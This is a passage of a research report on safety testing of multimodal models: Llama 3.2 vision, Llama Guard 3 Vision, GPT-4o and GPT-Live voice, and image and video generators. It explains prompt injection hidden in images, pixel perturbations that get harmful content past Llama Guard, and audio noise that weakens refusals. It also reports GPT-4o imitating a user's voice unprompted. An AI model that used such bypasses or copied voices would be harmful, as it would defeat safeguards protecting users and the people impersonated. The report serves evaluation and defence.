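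Meta may have meant only that pictures add no knowledge that would help with weapons, which is plausible. Without a description of the tests, outsiders cannot tell whether they included laboratory photographs. The card's heading for this part also lists radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, although the uplift study Meta describes covered only chemical and biological ones.

The support for the child safety finding is weaker still. Meta's paragraph on it is almost word for word the one in the Llama 3.1 card, and mentions the extra languages Llama 3 had learned but not images. The earlier work probably still holds for typed requests, because the language model is unchanged. It cannot show what the vision model does when somebody uploads a photo of a real child and asks for abusive text about them. According to the Llama 3 paper, Meta scanned its training images for child abuse material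 and removed sexual and violent pictures. This limits what the model learned, but is little evidence of how it responds to an uploaded photo. Meta should have tested this before release, and if it did, it should have said so in the card.

### Hacking

The case for carrying over the hacking results is the strongest of the three. For the uplift study in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each attempted one hacking challenge with the internet alone and then a similar one with help from the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither novices nor experts did significantly better with the model. If anything, the order should have favoured it, because everyone had already practised on the first challenge.

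Meta also tested whether Llama 3 models could break into a machine with known weaknesses on their own. The 70-billion-parameter model failed in all 20 attempts, and the 405-billion-parameter model failed in all 23. Image input seems unlikely to have changed that, because an attacker could usually describe a login page or a network diagram in words instead of showing the model a picture. CAPTCHAs are an exception, and Meta reports no test of them for Llama 3.2.

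Besides uplift to attackers, the security risk includes attacks on applications that use the model. An attacker can hide instructions in the material the model processes. In Meta's own tests, such prompt injections in text succeeded 21.7% of the time against the 405-billion-parameter model. Image input lets attackers hide instructions in pictures too, but Prompt Guard, the filter that Meta supplies against these attacks, checks only text.

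Meta states in the documentation that the Llama 3.2 vision models do not support tool calls when the input includes an image. This reduces the danger, because a malicious image should not lead directly to a sent email or a deleted file. However, a developer can still write software that acts on the model's answers. The finding that Llama 3.1 gave hackers no significant uplift is not evidence that such software is safe from malicious images.

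### What Meta left to developers

Meta describes developers as being "in the driver seat" for safety. It expects them to write a policy for their application, add filters, build their own test set, and tune the model where it tests poorly. It also expects them to check specifically whether the model identifies people. Under the licence, developers accept the model as it is and are solely responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose. The use policy also requires them to tell their users about any known dangers.

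There is a good argument for this division of labour. Meta cannot know whether a developer will use the model to read receipts or to sort photos for a dating site, and the second use needs far more work on privacy. But a developer with two employees would struggle to recruit experts in child protection and will want to rely on Meta's testing, so it needs to know what Meta's tests found.

The developer may also be running something different from what Meta tested. In its general safety evaluations, Meta tested Llama models combined with input and output filters. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the model unless they add the filters themselves. For text, the Llama 3 paper reports that Meta's filter cut violations by 65% on average across its tests, so the unfiltered model produced nearly three times as many. Meta also offers each vision model in a pretrained version without the safety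 fine-tuning described in the card. This version is for developers who want to adapt the model to their own purposes, and they have to make it refuse harmful requests themselves.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta released a filter for the vision models on the same day as the models themselves. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta made the filter by fine-tuning the 11-billion-parameter vision model to classify conversations. The developer gives the filter either a user's text and image or the whole exchange, including the model's answer. The filter returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, which of 13 categories the content falls into, such as violent crime or self-harm.

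The team kept most of its existing text categories but widened the one for privacy. If a user uploads a photo and asks who the person is, the filter should flag any answer that tries to name them, even if the name is wrong. This makes sense because a stranger may suffer from being mistaken for somebody else.

Chi and colleagues compared the filter with GPT-4o on Meta's internal test set.

| What the filter checks | Classifier | Harmful items caught | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
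|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 62.3% | 5.2% |
| User's prompt | GPT-4o | 84.3% | 48.5% |
| Model's answer | Llama Guard 3 Vision | 91.6% | 1.6% |
| Model's answer | GPT-4o | 78.8% | 24.3% |

The comparison somewhat favors Llama Guard, because the team had trained it for this task but gave GPT-4o only written definitions of the categories. GPT-4o also sometimes refused to classify an item, and the team counted each refusal as "unsafe". Still, Llama Guard clearly works better on answers than on prompts. Chi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects. Whether the request is harmful depends on which object the person means, and the answer usually makes that clear.

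When most conversations are harmless, a developer who blocks everything the filter flags can block more harmless answers than harmful ones, even if the false alarm rate is low. For example, if 10 in 1,000 answers are harmful, the filter would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 16 of the others. The filter's performance also varied by category. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.995 for weapons of mass destruction and 0.698 for child exploitation, which is also the weakest area of Meta's card.

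Anyone can download the filter, so an attacker can practise on a private copy. Chi and colleagues did this with 100 harmful conversations that included images. They changed each colour value in the pictures by no more than 8 on a scale of 255, choosing the changes that most increased the chance of a "safe" verdict. The share of harmful prompts that got past the filter rose from 21% to 70%. When the filter checked the model's answers instead, the share that got through rose only from 6% to 22%, and it did not exceed 27% even with no limit on changes to the picture. The researchers recommend checking both prompts and answers. That is sound advice for an honest developer, but expensive for a small one because the filter is as large as the smaller vision model. The filter also handles only one image at a time and works best in English.

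None of this affects a person who runs the model at home and leaves the filter out.

### Developers in the European Union

The use policy denies the licence for the vision models to individuals who live in the European Union and to companies whose principal place of business is there. The restriction does not apply to people who use a finished product built with the models. For example, a student in Lyon may not download the model to study its refusals, but may use an app that a Texas company built with it.

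Neither the policy nor the card gives a reason for the exclusion. It did little to reduce the risk to Europeans, who can still appear in photos that the Texan company's customers upload. It also meant that fewer people could lawfully examine the model. That is a real drawback for a release that leaves so much testing to others, and European researchers are among those best placed to find faults in languages other than English.

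### Copies and fine-tuned versions

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, hosts many copies and altered versions of Llama models. Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes one to include the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". If they have used Llama to make another model, its name must begin with "Llama". The licence does not require them to include the model card or say which of Meta's safety findings still apply, so the next user may receive the legal terms without the safety findings.

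Some distributors handle this well. Positron AI's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* is a copy of one of Meta's text models. The company states that the files are identical to Meta's, lists checksums that let anyone confirm this in minutes, and links to Meta's card for the evaluations. Because the files are identical, Meta's findings apply to the copy. That reasoning doesn't cover the compressed versions Positron AI makes from it, because compression changes the parameters.

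Other repositories on Hugging Face copy Meta's text under a new name, including the sample code that loads Meta's original model. If the weights in such a repository differ from Meta's, its users will read about tests of a different model. Researchers can also misread an original card. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) claims that synthetic training examples were meant to make the 90-billion-parameter model more robust to hostile images, and cites Meta's card for that model. In the 11-billion-parameter model's card, which covers both sizes, Meta mentions more than three million synthetic examples without connecting them to robustness, and warns that the models "may not always be robust to adversarial prompts".

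Most model cards contain very little safety information. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that 67% of models on Hugging Face had a card, and that the median card was about 238 words long. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues searched 461,181 cards from July 2024 for sections on risks, limitations or misuse. They found such sections in 14% of the cards, but 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. Most were the website's template, left unfilled. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, described any actual risk.

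A newer count gives a higher figure. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) recorded a safety risk assessment for 9.76% of about 98,000 models, and technical limitations for 16.74%. These percentages are better treated as rough estimates, because they depend on software that sorts a card's contents into fixed fields and seems to miss a good deal. For example, it found no intended use for any model, although that is a standard heading in cards such as Meta's.

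Popular models are better documented. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-related fields, but only 21.2% referred to a use policy. Within this group, download counts did not predict how thorough the documentation was. The developer's identity mattered more, and Meta and Google used more safety terms than most. Many of the safety sections contained only general warnings that a model might produce harmful content and did not describe any testing.

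These surveys mix original models with altered ones, so they do not measure how much information is lost from one version to the next. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) gives some idea from a small sample. It records whether the cards of seven altered versions of Llama 3.2's smallest text model contain a safety note, and four do. The other three include models trained for coding and for calling software functions, whose makers may not have thought safety was relevant. One of the four with a note is a version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, so a safety note does not show that the original safety training survives.

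Chae and colleagues call this loss "documentation decay". They propose a standard safety card that would list the models from which a new one descends, the source of its safety training, and the failures observed under realistic misuse. They would also rewrite a common open-source licence so that a model card replaces the copyright notice. They also suggest signing cards cryptographically and having websites automatically pass information about a model's origins to its descendants. Cards could still be false or outdated, since developers would be reporting on themselves. Even so, a short statement of what the maker changed and which tests they repeated would help the next developer decide what to test. Meta could require such a statement in its licence, which already specifies how a derived model's name must begin.

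## Voice: GPT-4o

OpenAI first released GPT-4o, a model that can take in and produce speech directly, with text output only. By August 2024, a small group of ChatGPT users could talk to it through a new feature, Advanced Voice Mode. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes OpenAI's tests of that feature.

Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT's original voice feature chained three models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. The language model received only text, so findings about typed requests also applied to spoken ones, apart from transcription errors. GPT-4o processes audio directly in a single network. It can pick up an accent, a tone of voice or a second person talking in the background, and it could in principle answer in anyone's voice.

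OpenAI focused its new tests on speech. It rechecked text and images and reported no risks beyond those in its GPT-4 and GPT-4V system cards. It tested GPT-4o without voice for hacking, biological threats and autonomous action, and rated these risks low. Two outside groups, METR and Apollo Research, did not test voice either. OpenAI still concluded that voice "doesn't meaningfully increase" the risks its Preparedness Framework covers.

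That resembles the claim it had made about images a year earlier, but the claim is easier to defend for speech because people can usually type whatever they could say. Voice might still help someone wearing gloves in a laboratory ask questions while working, but none of the tests covered that.

### Four phases of red teaming

More than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries.

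| Phase | Red teamers | State of the model | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early, still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | One exchange |
| 2 | 30 | Early safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | One or several exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Improved safety measures | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Several exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Candidates for release, in the iPhone app | Audio, video | Audio | Several exchanges in real time |

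Because testing started early, OpenAI had time to act on what the testers found. It turned their findings into scored tests and, in some cases, new training data. It also reused their recordings to check its safeguards, and found from the multilingual ones that its filter for unauthorised voices worked less consistently in some languages than in others.

Only the last phase used the app that ordinary users would have. Testing of the version for other companies' software was still continuing when OpenAI published the card, so the findings are a better guide to ChatGPT than to a telephone helpline another company might build on the same model.

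### Turning text tests into speech

OpenAI wanted to reuse its many text tests from earlier models, so it converted each question to audio with Voice Engine, its system for generating human-sounding speech. It then played the audio to GPT-4o and scored a transcript of the spoken answer as it would have scored a typed reply.

Voice Engine can also imitate a voice from a sample. OpenAI used this to ask GPT-4o the same questions in 27 English-speaking voices from many countries and compare the results with those for three of OpenAI's standard voices. On four tests of knowledge and common sense, GPT-4o did slightly worse with the 27 voices, but the difference was not significant. Its refusals did not vary with the voice either. Voice Engine's ability to imitate voices also makes it risky, because a fraudster could use it to impersonate someone.

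OpenAI acknowledged three limits of the method:

- **The recording may be wrong.** A question about the width of a telescope is easy to read aloud, but one full of algebraic notation is not. If GPT-4o answers incorrectly, the fault may lie with Voice Engine. OpenAI left out or rewrote such questions, reasoning that people were unlikely to ask them in a voice chat.
- **People do not talk like Voice Engine.** They mumble, get upset, and ask questions in the car with the radio on. Apart from accents, the tests covered little of this variety.
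- **A transcript contains only words.** If GPT-4o gave a harmless answer in a menacing tone, or switched to a stranger's voice halfway through, the transcript would look fine.

The first limit mostly makes the scores noisier. The other two are more serious because they leave out the ways speech differs from text.

### What the tests found

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's spoken answers with its typed ones, and the finished model with an early version.

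| What GPT-4o should do | Compared with | Score in that comparison | Finished model, in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid unsafe answers | Same model in text | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Avoid refusing harmless requests | Same model in text | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Decline to identify a speaker by voice | Early version | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Name the speaker of a famous quotation | Early version | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Respond correctly to questions about a speaker's traits | Early version | 0.60 | 0.84 |

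The refusals that GPT-4o had learned from text carried over to speech almost completely. OpenAI could not have assumed this, since Meta had trouble with other languages in Llama 3. OpenAI did not claim that everything else GPT-4o had learned also carried over. It tested the model's medical knowledge only with written questions and said that someone still needed to check whether those results held in speech.

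The figures in the first two rows come from the main text of the PDF. In the PDF's appendix and the web version, OpenAI gives 0.99 for text and 1.0 for speech on what appears to be the same safety test, and 0.89 and 0.91 for harmless requests. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Both sets support the claim that refusals carry over, but their failure rates differ. A score of 0.93 means seven unsafe answers in 100, and a score of 1.0, after rounding, means fewer than one.

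OpenAI's test of speaker identification distinguished between a person's voice and their words. GPT-4o should name Abraham Lincoln if asked whose words a stranger is reciting in a recording of "four score and seven years ago", but it should decline to identify a celebrity who says something unremarkable. The finished model identified, or tried to identify, a speaker in about one in 50 cases where it should have declined, and it failed to answer in about one in six cases where an answer was permitted. OpenAI had not published both error rates for faces in GPT-4V.

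The last row combines two kinds of question. GPT-4o should refuse to guess what a voice cannot reveal, such as how intelligent someone is. It may comment on what a voice plausibly can reveal, such as an accent, as long as it hedges. A score of 0.84 leaves 16 wrong responses in 100, and the card does not break these down by kind of question. The breakdown matters because refusing to discuss an accent is a nuisance, while telling an employer that a job applicant sounds unintelligent could keep that person from being hired.

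OpenAI also ran its existing text filter on transcripts of what the user and the model said. It blocked requests for erotic or violent speech because hearing such material may affect people more than reading it. OpenAI had not designed this safeguard for sounds without words, such as moans, screams or gunshots, but it had some evidence that the model declined to produce sound effects. Music needed a separate filter, and during the limited release OpenAI told GPT-4o not to sing.

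### The model that copied a user's voice

OpenAI used the term "unauthorised voice generation" to mean GPT-4o speaking in any voice other than the ones the company had prepared with actors. A user might cause this deliberately, for instance by uploading a recording of a company director and asking the model to request a bank transfer in the director's voice. It also happened in testing when nobody had asked for it. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model shouts "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice like the red teamer's.

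OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages, which can occur when a user coughs or talks to the model hands-free while driving. Spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or garbled. A text test read aloud by Voice Engine probably would not have revealed the problem, because every recording would contain a complete, audible question. The transcript also would not have shown whether the model had switched voices.

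OpenAI trained GPT-4o to use only the approved voices. It also built a filter that checks the output as the model speaks and ends the conversation if the voice does not match. The filter caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's own tests, which included clips of the model copying a voice from the prompt. In English, its recall (the share of real deviations it caught) was 1.0, and its precision (the share of its blocks that were correct) was 0.96.

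Precision depends on how common deviations are in the test, and OpenAI did not publish that figure. Suppose 50 of 100 test clips were deviations. The filter caught all of them, so for 96% of its blocks to be correct, it must also have blocked about two of the 50 normal clips, a false alarm rate of about 4%. If only one clip in 1,000 were a deviation in everyday use, the filter would block that clip and about 42 normal ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

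The result depends heavily on this assumption. If a tenth of the test clips were deviations, the false alarm rate would be about 0.5%, and nearly a fifth of the blocks in everyday use would be correct. Under either assumption, the published precision is a poor guide to how often the filter would interrupt people for no reason. OpenAI may have been right to accept some false alarms, since a dropped call is less alarming than an assistant that starts talking in the caller's own voice. It admitted that the filter was ending more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

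### Can a synthetic voice change a vote?

Persuasion was the only area of the Preparedness Framework in which OpenAI tested the voice itself. Red teamers had gotten GPT-4o to repeat false claims and invent conspiracy theories. They worried that listeners might find these more convincing than readers would, especially if the model spoke with emotion.

OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where one party was expected to win the Senate race comfortably. Participants either listened to a clip or held a conversation, and the voice was either GPT-4o's or a person's. OpenAI measured how far their party preference in a hypothetical election shifted, and measured it again a week later. The web version of the card gives these effects:

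| What participants heard | Immediate effect | Effect after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Conversation with a person | 8.85% | 1.78% |
| Clip of GPT-4o | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Clip of a person | 7.82% | 1.19% |

GPT-4o's clips shifted participants' opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations. After a week, most of the effect had faded for both GPT-4o and human speakers. After the follow-up survey, OpenAI played participants arguments for the opposing side so that the experiment would not leave their opinions changed.

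Using thresholds it had set in advance, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice as a low persuasion risk and its text as just reaching medium. These ratings don't show that the model was less persuasive in speech than in writing. The text study measured opinions on political issues such as abortion and immigration, and compared the model's writing with that of professionals. To measure the effect of voice, OpenAI would have had to give one group a spoken argument and another group the same argument in writing.

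Comparing one conversation with another also leaves out cost. A campaign has to pay each human caller, who can talk to only one voter at a time. If a model has two-thirds of a caller's effect and can talk to thousands of people at once, it could have more influence overall. The effect's short duration is more reassuring, although even a week could matter just before an election. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework.

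### Emotional reliance

During early testing, OpenAI noticed that some people spoke to GPT-4o as if they had a relationship with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these remarks harmless but thought a human-sounding voice might increase attachment. People might then need less human company, which could comfort lonely people but damage healthy relationships. OpenAI reported no measurement of this risk in the system card and said it would study it further.

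In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies. *Investigating affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) focused on Advanced Voice Mode. According to the MIT Media Lab, part of the study compared users' survey answers with features of their conversations.

The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person at random to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. At the start and end, participants answered questions about loneliness and time spent with other people. The researchers also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use,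 meaning compulsive use that harms the user.

Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. The coefficients ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. The advantage faded with longer daily use. Heavy users of the neutral voice spent less time with other people and had more problematic use than heavy users of text.

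This result does not support the fear that voice makes people dependent, but it is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers compared people with equal use. That comparison leaves out any effect voice had by encouraging people to talk for longer. People with the neutral voice used ChatGPT for 28% longer each day than people who typed, and those with the expressive voice used it for 42% longer. A company deciding whether to launch a voice feature needs to know the total effect, including the effect of this extra use.

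People who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Nolan (2025) reported this link for Fortune in *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. The headline suggests that heavy use may cause loneliness, which the trial cannot establish. Although Fang and colleagues chose who got a voice, they did not control how long anyone talked, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain changes over the four weeks.

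The trial provides little evidence about the people OpenAI had most reason to worry about. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot, the kind designed to act as a friend or partner. The expressive voice also came with instructions to respond more warmly, so the effect of how it sounded can't be separated from the effect of what it said. Four of the eleven researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes a replication by people with no stake in the product more valuable, though it does not invalidate the results.

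### Tests with real speech

In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Live, which has replaced Advanced Voice Mode as the default voice in ChatGPT. It listens and speaks at the same time, and passes difficult questions to a separate model in the background. OpenAI said that by then more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT through voice features or dictation.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes two sets of tests. For the first, OpenAI generated difficult requests from its safety policies and turned them into speech, much as it had for GPT-4o. For the second, it drew on recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations. The scores below compare the share of satisfactory answers from the larger version of GPT-Live with that from the latest version of Advanced Voice Mode.

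| Category | Real speech: older model | Real speech: GPT-Live | Generated speech: older model | Generated speech: GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

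On emotional reliance, GPT-Live did much better than the older model on generated requests but slightly worse on real ones. The drop was not statistically significant and may be chance, but the large improvement on generated requests did not appear with real users. Generated requests usually make the danger plain. OpenAI attributes the difference to real conversations being longer and more ambiguous, and to users who sometimes keep pushing the model towards an unsafe answer.

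This bears on the second limit OpenAI acknowledged in 2024. If OpenAI had relied on generated speech alone, it would have recorded a clear success on emotional reliance. The test with real speech also somewhat favours the new model, because OpenAI built the test around cases the old model had handled imperfectly. A model with different weaknesses should do better on those cases even if it is no safer overall, so the lack of improvement on reliance and mental health is more notable.

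OpenAI now has a score for emotional reliance, which rates the model's answers. The score can show whether GPT-Live responds well to someone who says they have no one else to talk to, but not whether months of conversation make people more likely to say so. OpenAI says it is monitoring this after release.

### Attacks through sound

Safety training that works on clear speech may fail on a bad recording. OpenAI reported anecdotal evidence of this in GPT-4o in 2024. Background noise, echoes and poor sound quality all seemed to weaken the model's safety behaviour, and so did interrupting it while it was talking. OpenAI gave no failure rates.

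An attacker could exploit these weaknesses deliberately. The simplest approach is to read a known text jailbreak aloud, but a filter that checks transcripts would probably recognise the words. Changing the sound is harder to detect, because a noisy recording may produce the same transcript as a clean one and still get a different response from the model. The attack on Meta's image filter relied on small changes to pictures, and similar changes to a recording could plausibly work too.

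OpenAI's red teamers tried altered audio on GPT-Live with all the surrounding filters switched off. They also tested child-like voices, impersonation, scams and speaker identification. They ran the first round before the model had any safety training, so that OpenAI could see what the training changed, and two more as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The model's handling of voice cloning and impersonation complied with OpenAI's policies from the start, but its handling of sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance needed more work. OpenAI says the later rounds confirmed that its fixes were robust. It published no success rates for any of these attacks, so outsiders cannot tell whether noise and echoes still weaken the model's refusals, or by how much.

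Live speech is harder to filter than text. A text service can hold back an answer until a filter has checked all of it, but in a voice conversation the user may hear the first half of a harmful sentence before the filter has enough words to recognise it. GPT-Live's filters check the conversation as it happens and can steer the model towards a safer answer, play a spoken warning or end the call.

### What the newest voice models inherit

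OpenAI tested GPT-Live less for catastrophic risks than it had tested GPT-4o. Its Safety Advisory Group decided that the voice model on its own could not plausibly reach the High level in any area. OpenAI did not test for AI self-improvement, on the grounds that GPT-Live was less capable than GPT-5.5, which it had already assessed. For biology and chemistry, it relied mainly on the background model's safeguards and added monitors that can end a call.

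These are better reasons than the footnote in the GPT-4V card. If GPT-5.5 writes the answer to a chemistry question, its safeguards apply whether the question was spoken or typed. For hacking, OpenAI pointed out that GPT-Live could not run code and had few tools of its own. It also identified a change that would make the finding out of date, promising to reassess the safeguards before giving GPT-Live more tools.

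GPT-Live launched with GPT-5.5 in the background, and OpenAI plans to substitute newer models as it releases them. With each substitution, the voice assistant may gain capabilities even though the voice model is unchanged. The new background model will have its own system card, but that card may not cover how the two models behave together. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-Live come from tests of the two models combined.

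OpenAI has also kept the older voice models available because GPT-Live could not handle video or screen sharing at launch. Anyone who wants to show the assistant something while talking must use a model that did worse on most of the tests above.

The risk of imitation has changed less. GPT-Live uses nine preset voices and has safeguards against copying a real person's voice. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has added a watermark to supported audio, which lets people check whether a recording came from its models. This could help a journalist check a suspicious clip, but a recording without the watermark may still have come from another company's voice cloner. Some of GPT-4o's smaller faults have persisted. In 2024, red teamers heard it speak other languages with a non-native accent, and eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained* reports that GPT-Live spoke Hindi with a heavy American accent in a demonstration.

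Companies that build their own voice products get less information at launch. In May 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model that other companies can connect to their software to search for homes or change a hotel booking. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) gives scores for reasoning and following instructions but none for safety. It says that filters can halt a harmful conversation. It also says that developers must tell people they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, which it may not be to a caller who hears such a natural voice.

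## Images and video of real people: Sora 2 and Grok

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, and an app for sharing them. Just before Christmas that year, users of the social network X got a button that let them edit any picture on the site with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both products could depict real people doing things they had never done. OpenAI published a system card on the day of release and designed Sora 2 to depict only people who had agreed to it. Grok users needed only a photo and a short written instruction, and some used it to digitally undress strangers in photos.

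### OpenAI's rules on public figures

Before Sora 2, OpenAI had tried two other rules for depicting public figures. The first came with DALL·E 3, the image generator it added to ChatGPT in October 2023, which worked from text alone. OpenAI tried to stop it from depicting any public figure because of concerns about misinformation and consent. ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others. For example, it changed a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele in Hawaii to ask for "a political leader" instead. OpenAI also used a blocklist of names, and it filtered finished pictures because an early version sometimes drew a real celebrity when asked for "a famous pop-star", according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). Red teamers could also get a picture of a particular person by describing them without naming them.

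To test the block, OpenAI had GPT-4 write 500 requests for pictures of public figures. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the resulting images from the early version and in none from the launch version. OpenAI then tried 500 requests from early users that it had found likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% still produced one. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of these requests, the image component blocked another 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without a public figure.

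A complete block also rules out political cartoons and illustrations for history lessons. OpenAI cited uses like these when it added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025 and relaxed the rule. The model could now depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It still had to refuse sexual, hateful and some violent images of them, as it did for anyone in an uploaded photo. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" to be protected, and argued that developers worry about worst cases and overlook the everyday enjoyment that a blanket refusal prevents.

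An opt-out list is not adequate protection, even though that criticism of the DALL·E 3 rule is fair. To use the list, people have to know that it exists and that the model can depict them. A senator has staff to handle this, but a teacher briefly famous for a viral video probably does not. The list also seems of little use to private individuals, whom the model can draw from an uploaded photo but not from a name.

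### Editing photographs with GPT-4o

Unlike DALL·E 3, GPT-4o could alter a photograph and return a photorealistic result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists this capability among the new risks. OpenAI ran no further tests under its Preparedness Framework and relied on its existing results for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the framework, which covers only catastrophic harm, but protection for people in photographs therefore depended on OpenAI's other tests.

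OpenAI used several layers of protection. The chat model could refuse a request, one set of filters could block the prompt, and another could block the finished image. OpenAI tested the filters on three sets of requests, with and without the chat model's refusals.

| Source of the requests | Protection | No policy violation | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside red teamers | Filters only | 95.5% | 94.1% |
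| Outside red teamers | Filters and chat refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Automated red teaming | Filters only | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Automated red teaming | Filters and chat refusals | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Written to resemble real use | Filters only | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Written to resemble real use | Filters and chat refusals | 93.2% | 99.3% |

Letting the chat model refuse the red teamers' requests prevented about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the share of harmless requests refused. Surprisingly, nearly 7 in 100 realistic requests still led to a violation, more than in either adversarial set, and OpenAI does not explain why. The realistic requests were also text only, so OpenAI's most realistic test did not cover photo editing.

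OpenAI was stricter about children, and at launch it blocked all edits to realistic photos of them. This required a classifier to tell children from adults. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults, because OpenAI had tuned it to label doubtful cases as children. ChatGPT might therefore refuse to edit a young-looking woman's photo of herself, but this is much less serious than the opposite error, which would let someone edit a photo of a real child.

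### How Sora 2 handled consent

OpenAI returned to a stricter rule for video six months later. It explained in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that Sora was more realistic than its image generator and added motion and sound. Sora 2 was supposed to refuse requests for videos of public figures and to block depictions of any other real person who had not opted in.

People opted in by creating a cameo, a stored likeness of their appearance and voice. They chose who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see every video made with it, including other users' drafts, and delete any they disliked. This protects people better than an opt-out list because it doesn't assume the consent of someone who has never heard of Sora. But withdrawing permission could not recall videos that had already been downloaded.

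OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) names two main new risks, the use of a person's likeness without consent and misleading videos. It also covers risks known from the first Sora, such as sexual and violent material, and refers readers to the earlier card for details of OpenAI's protections against child abuse imagery. This is more a list of harms than a threat model, since OpenAI does not describe who would cause them or how. However, the safeguards suggest one kind of attacker, someone who already has pictures of the victim. At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of images showing realistic people and accepted no uploaded video, so a man could not easily turn photos of his former partner into a video.

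Filters checked each prompt before Sora 2 made a video. Other filters then examined the video's frames, a transcript of its sound and a written description of the scene, and a separate reasoning model could block the video. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to the public feed and to users it believed were under 18. As in the GPT-4o voice tests, the transcript could not show whose voice was in the audio.

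### Watermarks and metadata

Some deception depends on context that no filter can detect. A video of a man apologising for being late is harmless unless someone sends it to his employer as genuine. For such cases, OpenAI relied partly on provenance marks, which help people find out where a video came from. Sora 2 videos carried C2PA metadata, a record of a file's origin in a format that other companies also use. Downloaded videos had a visible moving watermark, and OpenAI kept internal tools for tracing a video or recording back to Sora.

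These marks help a journalist who has the original file. They help less if somebody has filmed the screen and cropped out the watermark, because the new recording lacks the metadata. OpenAI acknowledged that no single method was sufficient. At launch it said that all videos carried a visible watermark, but by March 2026 it promised one only for "many" videos and for every shared video made from photos of people.

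Provenance marks also don't prevent harms that don't depend on deception. A fake sexual video can humiliate the woman it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. The filters have to stop such a video before anyone sees it.

### What the Sora 2 scores measured

OpenAI tested Sora 2's filters with thousands of prompts from red teaming. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse, graded the videos, and checked which ones the filters blocked.

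| Category | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |

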